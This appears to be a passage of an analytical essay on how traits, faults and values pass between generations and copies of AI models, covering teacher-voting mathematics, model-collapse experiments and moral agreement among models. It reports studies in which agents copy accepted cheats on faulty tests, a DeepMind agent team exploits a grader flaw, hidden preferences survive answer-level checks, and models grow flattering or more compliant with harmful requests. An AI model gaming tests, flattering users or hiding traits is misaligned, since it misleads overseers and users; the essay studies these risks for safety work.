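Now suppose that each student has n teachers, picked independently from the previous generation, and needs to copy the trait successfully from only one of them. If a share x of the previous generation has the trait, each teacher passes it on with probability fx. All n teachers fail to do so with probability (1 − fx)^n, so the share in the next generation is:

x′ = 1 − (1 − fx)^n

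While the trait is rare, a student seldom receives it from two teachers, so x′ is close to nfx and the share grows at first if nf is above 1. Growth slows as the trait spreads, because more students receive it from more than one teacher, and the share settles where x′ equals x. If nf is 1 or less, x′ is below x at every positive share and the trait dies out. Enquist and colleagues proved that the trait persists if and only if nf > 1. Two teachers are enough if f is above 0.5. With three teachers and f at 0.8, the share settles at about 99%.

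The formula applies to good and bad traits alike. With the same three teachers, a fault present in 1% of models would spread to 96% seven generations later.

The formula also assumes a very large population. In a small one, traits can disappear by chance, as the tortoises did in the pet stories. An established trait can still last a very long time. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so chance could matter a lot for AI lineages.

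### When most teachers must agree

A stricter rule passes on a trait only if the student copies it from at least two of three teachers. Writing y for fx, the probability of this is 3y² − 2y³. The share is stable where this equals x, and dividing both sides by x gives:

2f³x² − 3f²x + 1 = 0

This equation has a real solution only if 9f⁴ is at least 8f³, that is, if f is at least 8/9. Below that level, the majority rule eventually eliminates every trait, even one that every model has at the start. With f at 0.8, such a trait remains in 47% of models after five generations and has almost vanished after ten, so three teachers under this rule do worse than one.

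With f at 0.95, the equation has two solutions, 0.59 and 0.99. A trait that starts in more than 59% of models settles at 99%, and one that starts in fewer dies out. The table shows the share of models with a trait after ten generations.

| Rule | Good trait, in all models at first (f = 0.8) | Good trait, in all models at first (f = 0.95) | Fault, in 1% of models at first (f = 0.8) | Fault, in 1% of models at first (f = 0.95) |
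|---|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher | 11% | 60% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Any one of three | 99% | over 99.9% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Two of three | under 0.01% | 99% | 0% | 0% |

The majority rule does best at high fidelity only because the good trait in this example is common and the fault is rare. If 70% of models had learned the same misconception from a popular textbook, the rule would spread it to 99%. It would also eliminate a good habit that only one developer had instilled. A rule that preserves good values will also preserve equally common faults, unless it uses information from a source other than the teachers to distinguish the two.

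Real traits also come in degrees. A student trained on the average of its teachers' probabilities can end up with a weaker version of a trait, which neither rule allows for.

Developers can also train each new model on the trait directly, much as an animal can work out a skill alone. Suppose each model has a single teacher and inherits the trait with probability f if the teacher has it. If direct training succeeds with probability a in models that failed to inherit the trait, the share of models with the trait, x, settles where x = fx + (1 − fx)a. When f is 0.8, keeping the trait in 90% of models requires a to be about 0.64. Direct training that effective would give the trait to about 64% of models even without a teacher, so copying would add only about 26 percentage points.

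### When teachers lose the same traits

Both rules assume that teachers lose traits independently. If a student's three teachers are instead near copies of one another, either all of them have the trait or none does. If the student's three attempts to copy it still fail independently, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2³, or 0.992. The trait then has a 92% chance of lasting ten generations, but only a 45% chance of lasting a hundred. If the attempts also fail together, perhaps because the training data includes no situation where the trait would show, three teachers are no better than one, and the chance of lasting ten generations is again 11%.

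Models from different developers can lose the same features of their writing when they train on a shared pool of their own text. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) had eight small models from six organisations write text for a common pool. They then retrained each model from its original weights on the whole pool, and repeated this for five generations. Common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand. The models' writing also changed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.97 between each model's change and that of the other seven.

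The cause was a setting that Liu and Han used for every model, which penalised words already in a text. When they removed the penalties, the models used more of these common words in each generation and began to repeat themselves. Human text slowed the drift but did not change its direction. In a pool where one model had written half the text, replacing half of the whole pool with human writing reduced the drift by 42%. Training on a common pool would make any group of models more alike, so separately trained lineages might drift together less than these did. But lineages could also share a procedure like the word penalties, and any fault it caused would then appear in all of them.

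*Break Step* (2026) reports that models trained repeatedly on their own output deteriorated faster when every generation used the same random numbers to generate text. With fresh random numbers for each generation, five of eight models drifted only slowly, but the other three still became incoherent within three generations.

### One model or sixteen

Hodel and West tested whether a group of models degrades less than a single model over many rounds of training on model-written text. They made 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of OPT-125m and divided the same 0.8 million tokens of Wikipedia text equally among them. After training, each copy wrote continuations of its Wikipedia passages. The researchers pooled and shuffled this new text, divided it equally again, and trained each copy further on its share. They did this for ten rounds, then repeated the experiment with the smallest version of GPT-2.

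Hodel and West measured each model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles that it had not trained on. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token of real text, so lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, the same as guessing evenly among 20 tokens. Formally, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens. For a group, they averaged the perplexities of its members.

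The single model did best at first, since it had the most data. But its perplexity rose quickly, and a group of four models had the lowest average over all ten rounds, for both OPT and GPT-2. The group of sixteen started worst and improved as the rounds went on. When the researchers extended the OPT experiment to twenty rounds, the best number of models kept rising. The best number of models also rose with model size. With a version of OPT nearly three times as large, a single model deteriorated more sharply, and sixteen models did best over ten rounds.

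Replacing 10% of the generated text with real Wikipedia text in each round lowered perplexity, especially for the single model. It hardly changed the best number of models, which still rose with the number of rounds. Sampling more randomly, which makes the generated text more varied, also had little effect on that number.

Hodel and West attribute these results to what they call effective data quality. Training text helps a model if it is closer to real text than the model's own current predictions are, and text that is further away harms it. A model's own output mostly repeats what the model has already learned, including its mistakes. Another model may have kept something that this one lost, so its output can still be useful. Similarly, in Enquist's model with several teachers, a trait that one teacher has lost can still reach the student through another.

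The second part of their explanation is that splitting the data exposes each model to less bad text. Once the generated text is poor enough to do harm, a model that trains on less of it deteriorates less, and each of sixteen models trains on only a sixteenth. Some of the benefit of splitting might therefore come from this reduced exposure rather than from models correcting one another. The researchers checked this by training single models on different amounts of their own output, and found that the amount alone did not explain the differences. Two identical models that each trained on the full dataset also deteriorated much as one did, so extra copies alone gave no protection.

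Hodel and West ran the comparison most relevant to separate lineages. They paired an OPT model with a GPT-2 model, trained both on the same Wikipedia text, and compared this pair with two models of one family, keeping the amount of data the same. The mixed pair had consistently lower perplexity. This suggests that differences in pretraining can help even without splitting the data, although they tested only two models at a time.

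These models were all tiny by current standards, with at most about 355 million parameters. In the main experiment, the members of each group started from the same pretrained model and differed only in their share of the data. Humans wrote the prompts for new text in every round, so even the runs without added real data included some human writing. Most importantly, perplexity does not measure values, so a group could keep predicting Wikipedia well even if every member stopped reporting failed tests.

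In Liu and Han's experiment, letting one model write 90% of the pool slowed the drift, so that after five generations the group was about two and a half generations behind. Liu and Han attribute the difference from Hodel and West's result to the design. Hodel and West trained each model on a separate share of the data, so using fewer models removed differences between them, whereas Liu and Han trained all eight models on the same text.

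In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) analyse such groups as networks, with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from it. They count a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. For linear regression and a broad class of other statistical models, they prove that collapse depends on whether every source a model learns from can be traced back to a stable one, such as natural data or a model that no longer changes. In one of their examples, a model that learns only from itself collapses, and so does a second model that learns from it, even though the second also learns from a stable source. By this reasoning, a developer who adds a teacher should check where that teacher's data came from.

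### How values change over generations

Researchers have also followed particular traits through chains of models, though mostly with one teacher per generation. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and started a lineage from each. In each generation, they trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen model only on filtered lists of numbers from its predecessor, as in earlier experiments on subliminal learning. That copy then became the next teacher.

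When asked to choose an animal, the first models always mentioned owls. Their students did so 56% of the time, and the tenth generation 21% of the time. If every step had kept only 56% of the preference, less than 1% would have remained by the tenth generation. The later steps kept about 90% on average, and the losses shrank along the chain, so a constant f would have predicted poorly how long this trait lasted. Vo and colleagues could not tell whether the preference would eventually disappear or level off. They also chose two of the three lineages because the first teacher produced many usable number lists, so other lineages might lose the trait sooner.

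A trait can also persist without appearing in a model's answers. When the researchers removed the standing instructions used in training, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their activations were still shifted in the direction associated with the preference. Adding the shift from one of these models to the original Qwen model's activations made it mention owls in about 19% of answers, averaged over the three lineages, even without those instructions. A developer that tests only a model's answers could therefore wrongly conclude that a fault has disappeared. Vo and colleagues leave open whether mixing several sources would weaken or reinforce such a trait.

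More visible traits also usually persisted or faded. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) studied seven, including flattery, contempt for humanity and a superstitious belief in luck. When each generation started from the original model and trained on its predecessor's answers, the traits rarely grew stronger. With enough training examples, a mystical, effusive style stayed about as strong for twenty generations. In experiments with documents instead of answers, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth also tended to make the models less coherent, and one model with the luck trait eventually replied almost entirely in emojis.

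Traits did grow reliably in one kind of training. Roe and colleagues repeatedly trained a model to prefer its latest answers to those of the original model, and kept the changed weights from one round to the next. When they restarted from the original weights each round, the growth mostly disappeared. They suggest developers could limit this kind of continual training as a defence.

Repeated training can also create a fault that the first teacher did not show. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) started with models that refused harmful requests and repeatedly trained them on their own initially safe answers. In each round, the version acting as teacher also saw a harmless extra cue. The models gradually became more willing to comply with harmful requests, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Here,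 too, the changed weights carried over between rounds, though *Break Step* found that carrying weights over made no difference to the quality of one small model's text. If a developer put several sound teachers through self-training like that in the 2026 study, all of them could end up with the same fault.

People's choices can also steer a lineage. *The Alignment Game* (2025) is a theoretical study of a model whose owner and the public repeatedly select which outputs to use for retraining. Depending on their preferences, the model can settle on a narrow consensus, a lowest-common-denominator compromise, or the owner's preferences with some refinement by the public. Small differences in preference can change the outcome. Having two groups choose therefore does not ensure that the model keeps a variety of values.

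Some new releases of commercial models have been safer than their predecessors, and others less safe. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared how often harmful prompts succeeded against successive models from four families. The success rate rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models, though Claude remained the safest family, and it fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. Developers change their data, training methods and safeguards between releases, so these figures do not show how much of the change came from learning from earlier models.

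## Differences among deployed copies

A developer can also look for variety within one generation, among the many copies of a model that run at the same time. These copies normally differ little because they have identical weights. In April 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic explained that every server running Claude loads the same unchanging file (quoted in Willison, 2024).

Copies that receive the same prompt therefore compute the same probabilities for the next token. Their answers can still differ, because a model usually picks each token at random according to those probabilities. In the story of the tracks by the henhouse, a model that gives the wrong answer, "cat", a probability of 0.72 will sometimes write "fox". But if nine copies vote, "cat" wins a majority about 92% of the time, so asking more copies makes the mistake more likely. The nine draws are independent, but the competence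 condition fails because the model usually gets this question wrong. Voting among copies corrects only occasional slips on questions that the model usually gets right, which is why thirty answers from one model were worth so little in the Fermi study.

Claude's constitution warns that because Claude operates at scale, its errors "can compound or be duplicated across conversations". It describes Claude's responses as "more like policies than individual choices" and suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message. If Claude misjudges the message for one user, it is likely to misjudge it for most of them. The constitution proposes restraint rather than variety as the remedy, saying that Claude should keep to conventional behaviour and prefer raising concerns or declining a task to taking drastic action of its own.

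### Ways to make copies differ

The easiest way to vary copies is to give them different instructions. This can change behaviour a lot, as OpenAI's "Nerdy" personality did with mentions of goblins, but the copies still share all their weights and therefore everything the model has learned wrongly. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, changing the prompt helped much less than changing the model.

A developer could instead fine-tune several variants of one model, each on different examples or towards a different goal. The variants differ in what they learn during fine-tuning but keep any fault of the checkpoint they started from. If only the random seed differs, fine-tuning adds little variety. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* showed this with two Qwen judges.

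Copies could also differ by keeping separate memories. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026) points out that instances of a model don't currently share memory, and that many exist only briefly to do one small part of a larger job. If copies kept notes over months of different work, they would come to know different things. They would still interpret those notes with the same weights, so a copy that misunderstands what a failed test means would also misunderstand its own records of failed tests.

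Copies built on different base models have the least in common, though they may still share public training text and hidden ancestry. This is also the most expensive option, unless the developer uses other companies' models. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on groups of AI agents, recommends varying models, training, prompts and styles of reasoning, but warns that this may make each agent less consistent or efficient. Askell and colleagues want Claude's character and values to stay fundamentally stable whatever it is working on. A developer with that aim would want copies that make different mistakes but have the same values, and it is not obvious that any of these methods can change the mistakes without also changing the values.

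Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how much variety a team of models contains. The Ringelmann effect is the tendency of people to contribute less each as a group grows, which the engineer Maximilien Ringelmann observed more than a century ago. In the main experiment, up to thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered each question separately, then read one another's answers and revised their own twice. Bertalanič and Fortuna put the rate at which two copies gave the same answer, suitably rescaled, into the formula for the effective number of votes. They called the result the effective team size. To see how it changes with the number of agents N, they modelled the correlation between agents as:

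correlation = c × N^(−β)

If β is zero, the correlation stays at c however many agents join, so the team's effective size has the usual ceiling of 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the correlation falls as the team grows, and the effective size keeps rising, though more slowly than the number of agents. After the copies had read one another's answers, β was close to zero on all three tests. Teams with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral models also had a ceiling, but a higher one.

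| Test | Most that copies of Qwen can be worth | Most that the mixed team can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Hard multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Hard) | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics problems (GSM-Hard) | 1.8 | 2.9 |

Mixing models was the only change tested that raised the ceiling; changing how the copies communicated did not. A version of Qwen with more than four times as many parameters had an even lower ceiling, close to 1 on both multiple-choice tests.

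These figures should be read cautiously because the measure counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones. Thirty independent models that were always right would have an effective size of 1. This partly explains why five copies of a reasoning model had an effective size of only 1.02 on the first test, where a single copy scored 87%. Most of the models were also small, which is another reason for caution. Still, the effect of mixing agrees with the Fermi study.

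### When differences lower the risk

Whether more variety is safer depends on how many faulty copies it takes to do harm. Suppose a developer deploys ten copies, each with a 10% chance of being faulty. If the copies are identical, there is a 10% chance that all ten are faulty and a 90% chance that none are. If their faults are independent, it is common for at least one to be faulty but rare for many to be.

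| Faulty copies needed for harm | Chance of harm, identical copies | Chance of harm, independent copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 65% |
| 2 | 10% | 26% |
| 3 | 10% | 7% |
| 6 | 10% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 10% | one in ten billion |

If the copies vote on a software change, six must be faulty to approve a bad one, and independence makes that almost impossible. If each copy holds the password to a database, one faulty copy can leak it, and independence makes a leak more than six times as likely. A developer can partly choose which row applies, for example by requiring several copies to approve an action before any of them can take it.

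The general rule depends on how harm grows with the number of faulty copies. Let h(k) be the harm that k faulty copies do out of n, and let p be the probability that any one copy is faulty. With identical copies, the expected harm is:

(1 − p) × h(0) + p × h(n)

On a graph of harm against k, this is the height of the straight line from h(0) to h(n) at k = pn, the average number of faulty copies. Making the copies differ only moves probability from the two ends of the line towards the middle. The average stays the same as long as p does. If each further faulty copy adds more harm than the one before, the curve lies below the line in the middle, so differences reduce the expected harm. If the first faulty copy causes most of the harm, the curve lies above the line, so differences increase the expected harm.

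Differences among copies don't change the expected harm when harm is proportional to the number of faulty copies. Suppose there are ten copies, each with a 10% chance of being faulty, and each faulty copy gives 100 patients a wrong dose. On average, 100 patients get a wrong dose whether the copies are identical or independent. But identical copies have a 10% chance of harming 1,000 patients, while independent copies would almost never harm so many at once. A developer might prefer independent copies because 100 patients are easier to treat than 1,000, but in that case the harm grows faster than the number of faulty copies.

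A harm that needs a fixed number of faulty copies lies below the line when few copies are faulty and above it when many are. Differences among copies therefore help only if the average number of faulty copies is comfortably below the number needed, which is the competence condition of the jury theorem again. For example, if each of the ten copies were faulty with probability 0.6, at least six would be faulty 63% of the time if the copies were independent, compared with 60% if they were identical.

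Real copies fall between identical and independent, and, as with votes, the risk depends on more than the correlation between their faults. Suppose that correlation is 0.5 and harm requires faults in six of the ten copies. If the shared weights determine the outcome for all ten copies together in half of cases, and the copies are independent in the rest, the risk falls from 10% to 5%. If each copy instead follows the tendency of the shared weights separately, like the voters with an opinion leader, the risk falls only to about 9%. Different prompts seem more likely to produce the second pattern, because each prompt shifts a copy slightly from the same starting point.

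Claude's constitution notes that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to act as a safeguard by refusing, as one of these "many hands". Soldiers and officials can each refuse for their own reasons, so a plot that needs most of them may fail even if some agree. An argument that persuades one copy of a model would probably persuade most of the others, so ten thousand copies are a weaker check than ten thousand people.

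### How contact makes copies alike

Even a varied group can lose its independence if its members see one another's answers. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues published an experiment in which students repeatedly estimated facts about Switzerland, such as its population density. Some saw the others' estimates between rounds. Their answers moved closer together and they grew more confident, but their average did not become reliably more accurate.

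Bertalanič and Fortuna found something similar on mathematics problems. Thirty copies of Qwen had an effective team size of about 6 when they revised their answers without seeing any others, but only 1.8 when they could read one another's answers. Revising alone raised accuracy by 18 percentage points and revising after reading the others' answers raised it by 16, so the benefit came from trying again. Much of the variety lost when copies read one another's answers consisted of different wrong answers, so losing it did less harm than one might infer from the drop in effective team size.

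Contact between copies can also spread misconduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and only 7% of its copies cheated when working alone.

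Vaid then put copies of the model in teams. Each team shared a record of the code its members had submitted, and an automatic check labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the copies that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model itself was unchanged, so testing a copy alone would have been a poor guide to how it behaved in a team.

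Suppose a fault spreads this easily among the ten copies in the earlier example. At least one copy is faulty at the start 65% of the time, and once the others have seen its work, six or more almost certainly have the fault. Because one initial fault is now enough, the chance of a harm that needs six faulty copies rises from 0.015% to about 65%, which is much worse than with identical copies.

A cheat's label affected whether other agents copied it, but rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. When an AI reviewer checked the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. One reason may be that the record showed them a way to pass a faulty test that every correct solution failed. Warnings were more effective when they came early. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied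 an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. None of the submissions had labels. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

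*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a similar case in a research project at Google DeepMind. A hundred agents were working together on 71 open problems and had correctly solved 37 of them when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The method for exploiting it spread through the agents' shared library, and within 27 minutes they had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

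Agents that behave alike in such incidents have not necessarily influenced one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which agents exchanged exploits on a message board. The agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the board spread the cheating. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem by controlling what each agent saw. They also show that a common cause can lead agents to cheat without any contact between them. When the instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated with no example to copy.

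Different base models might resist contagion better than different copies of one model do. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 but only from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A team with such a model would have at least one member likely to object. But Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a developer cannot assume that a model that resists one kind of cheating will resist another.

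Contact between agents is likely to grow. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, interactions between agents could outnumber those involving people before anyone understands how to make them go well.

### When the copies' work becomes training data

If a developer trains a successor on the logs of deployed copies, those copies become its teachers. Suppose that ten copies each have a 10% chance of having a fault, each supplies a tenth of the logs, and the successor learns the mixture. Its probability of showing the fault then equals the share of copies that have it. This is the proportional case, in which differences among the copies do not change the average. If the copies are identical, the successor has a 10% chance of inheriting the fault at full strength, whereas if they are independent, it usually inherits a weak version. To do better, the developer has to discard behaviour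 that only a minority of copies show. The successor then inherits the fault only if at least six copies have it, which has a 0.015% chance of happening when the copies are independent.

That filter works only if the copies have not influenced one another. In Vaid's teams, keeping whatever most agents did would have removed the cheating from the logs of agents that worked alone. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, it would have removed the honest work instead. It would then look as if dozens of agents had independently reached the same judgement, although most of them would have behaved honestly alone. Deleting duplicates might not reveal the problem, because when Vaid showed working cheats to single agents, those that cheated all wrote their own code.

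Selecting logs by success could be even worse. Correct solutions to Vaid's problems always failed the faulty test, so a developer who kept only accepted submissions to those problems would keep almost nothing but cheats, even from agents that worked alone and cheated 7% of the time. In the DeepMind project, 34 of the 71 apparent successes came from the flaw in the grader.

In Vaid's agents, whose weights stayed the same, the cheating habit mostly disappeared when a new copy took over. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems later in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a new copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. But training a successor on the logs would change the weights that every new copy starts from. Earlier studies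 that Vaid cites found that cheating learned in training can spread to unrelated tasks, though Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats in a training set would have that lasting effect.

A developer who wants to use such logs could record which copies had seen which others' work, and treat each connected group as a single source. The developer could also keep the first answer each copy gave before any contact, or run some copies in isolation. If cheating were common among connected copies and rare among isolated ones, the developer would know that the connected copies' agreement came from contact. The comparison would not reveal a fault in the shared weights, because the isolated copies would have it too.

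## Whether the argument carries over from facts to values

Condorcet's theorem applies to questions that have a right answer. A successor also learns values from its teachers, such as when to refuse a request or how to weigh honesty against kindness. It is less clear what would count as a mistake about values.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave twelve models a request from a grieving user for a letter in their late father's voice, with his favourite sayings and memories of a fishing trip. Three Claude models declined to write as the father, and the other nine did not. If these twelve models were teachers, training a successor on the majority's response would teach it to write the letter, which would correct an error only if the Claude models were wrong to decline.

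### What could make a teacher wrong

One possible standard is the developer's intent. A teacher is then wrong when it departs from the developer's specification, and people can check how often that happens. But a specification may not give a clear answer. Zhang and colleagues asked three AI judges whether responses from OpenAI's models complied with OpenAI's published specification, and any two judges agreed only 68% to 77% of the time.

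Under this standard, more competent teachers also tend to be less independent of each other. OpenAI's models all learned from the same specification, so they may share its gaps. Another company's models would probably have different faults, but they learned that company's intentions, which is a reason to trust them less about what OpenAI intends.

A teacher's values could instead count as wrong when they differ from what some group of people would conclude after careful thought. A developer could try to learn those conclusions by asking the group. But the same teacher may be competent by one country's standards but not by another's. If the group is evenly split, it has no majority view for a teacher to match, and the most accurate answer is that people disagree. It is also doubtful that teachers err independently, because developers train them on much the same human writing, which often records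 first reactions instead of considered judgements.

The most demanding standard is moral truth. If moral truth exists, the theorem would apply, but nobody has a set of known correct answers for measuring the teachers' competence. Suppose that several teachers had learned only from European writing of 1700. Most of them would probably have made the same error of accepting slavery, because they shared the outlook of the period, and the majority of a larger group would have been even more likely to accept it. If there is no moral truth, teachers cannot be wrong in this sense, and the theorem gives no reason to follow the majority.

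These standards can conflict even for one person. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) draws on Gabriel's distinction between the preferences people reveal by their choices, their ideal preferences, and their interests. Training on people's ratings rewards a model for satisfying their revealed preferences.

### When every teacher has learned to please

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong. On average, eleven AI models told the person they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

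In two further experiments with 1,604 people, those who received flattering responses became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those responses about 9% higher in quality. Competing developers who train on such ratings will therefore all reward flattery, even without any contact between them.

If the forum's verdicts are correct, the models were right slightly less than half the time, so on average they failed the competence condition on these posts. They might still do well across all disputes, because a model that always sides with the user is right whenever the user is. The competence condition fails on questions where a pleasing answer differs from a good one.

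Something similar happens on questions with checkable answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training a model with a reward based on human approval raised people's approval of its answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made the answers more accurate. People also made more mistakes when evaluating the trained model's answers.

If such training leaves each teacher with a 70% chance of giving a flattering answer to a question, a majority vote among nine independent answers will produce a flattering answer about 90% of the time.

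Some methods already aim for agreement among models. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) describes a way to merge several models' moral judgements and then adjust models that depart from the consensus. If the outlier is the only candid model in the group, this adjustment would remove its candour.

The teachers' scores alone cannot show whether the teachers share a bias. If every teacher scores a flattering answer one point higher than a candid one, the flattering answer may be better, or every teacher may overrate flattery. Afrin and Shihab recommend comparing the judges with two measures of quality that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate AI judge, but there is no exact checker for values.

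A little outside evidence can help a lot when right answers exist. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the model learned tricks that fooled its evaluator, but showing the evaluator the correct answer on just 1% of the mathematics prompts largely prevented this. A developer could try the same with values, but people would have to decide what the right answers were for that 1%.

### How alike models' values are

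Machidon and colleagues compared moral judgements by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 with those of human annotators. Their 500 short cases covered everyday morality, duties and excuses, justice, welfare and character. For some kinds of case, they also compared the reasons given, such as harm or a broken promise. They measured overlap as the number of reasons two annotators shared, divided by the number either gave.

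Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, studied 1,618 real dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, rewritten to make them harder for models to recognise. They recorded which of 60 values, such as autonomy or honesty, appeared in people's and models' explanations.

| Measure | Among models | Among people |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on moral verdicts (Machidon and colleagues) | 91% | 88% |
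| Overlap of reasons, everyday morality (Machidon and colleagues) | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Overlap of reasons, duties and excuses (Machidon and colleagues) | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Same reason, justice (Machidon and colleagues) | 76% | 73% |
| Share of mentions that went to the ten commonest values (Russo and colleagues) | 82% | 35% |

The models' verdicts were about as uniform as people's, but their explanations drew on a narrower set of values. Autonomy made up 22% of the values that models mentioned in the Reddit dilemmas, compared with 5.5% for people. The stated reasons may not be what produced the verdicts, so this is better evidence of how models justify their judgements than of how they reach them.

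The three models each matched the human majority on about 89% of the 500 cases. Given their 91% agreement with each other, this implies that two models both departed from the majority on about 7% of cases, compared with 1.3% if their departures had been independent. The correlation is about 0.56, which would make the three models worth about 1.4 independent votes. But only three people judged each case, and their rate of agreement implies that they split two to one on about 18% of cases. Other annotators might have reversed some of those majorities, so the true correlation may be lower.

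Russo and colleagues also tested a panel of ten models. For each dilemma, they compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of model answers that called it acceptable. The average gap was 0.25 for the best single models and 0.22 for the panel. When people were almost evenly divided, the panel's gap rose to about 0.3, because even the best models often gave the same verdict, usually "acceptable", nearly every time. Adding models therefore reproduced little of the disagreement among people.

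Models may also lean in the same direction. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different companies weighted moral concerns differently. Most, however, gave more weight to liberal concerns and less to conservative ones than a representative sample of US adults did, and more capable models differed more from that sample. Averaging such teachers would reduce their differences but not the lean they share. The study used few questions and responses, and its author calls the results preliminary.

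Models differ much more on harder choices. Zhang and colleagues generated over 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values, and the twelve models they tested diverged widely on more than 70,000 of them. The models often differed by company, with Claude models putting more emphasis on ethical responsibility and OpenAI's on efficiency. Choosing teachers from different companies may therefore add more variety in values than in factual answers, where company made little difference in several tests. But the researchers designed these requests to be difficult, so models would disagree less often in ordinary use.

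### Similar answers to open-ended questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how much models' responses vary on requests with many acceptable answers, such as writing a metaphor about time. They had 25 models answer each of 100 such requests 50 times, converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the lists were. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models, while answers to unrelated requests mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models with similar training may add little real diversity.

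In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Two metaphors about time can share a topic, a length and a style even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Pairs of answers with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, about the lower end of the range for answers from different models. Some repetition remained, though. The original study's pairs of answers to the same request passed a stricter threshold of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

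Neither study establishes whether models are less varied than people. In newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time involved a river, but people have made that comparison since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, then set them aside because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

### Consistent teachers, inconsistent majority

Even if every teacher has consistent values, the majority's judgements can contradict one another. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Suppose that an assistant should write the father's letter only if it would comfort the user (p) and would also be honest (q). Three teachers judge p, q and "p and q" as follows:

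| | p: comforting | q: honest | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | yes | yes | yes |
| Teacher B | yes | no | no |
| Teacher C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority holds that the letter would be comforting and that it would be honest, but denies that it would be both. List and Pettit proved that other voting rules have the same problem. If a rule accepts any combination of individually consistent views, counts members equally and treats all propositions alike, it cannot guarantee that the group's judgements will be complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them.

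A group can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of these requirements. If the developer takes votes only on p and q and derives the conclusion from the results, the assistant writes the letter. If one teacher has authority over the others, the group's judgements are consistent, but the other teachers' judgements no longer count.

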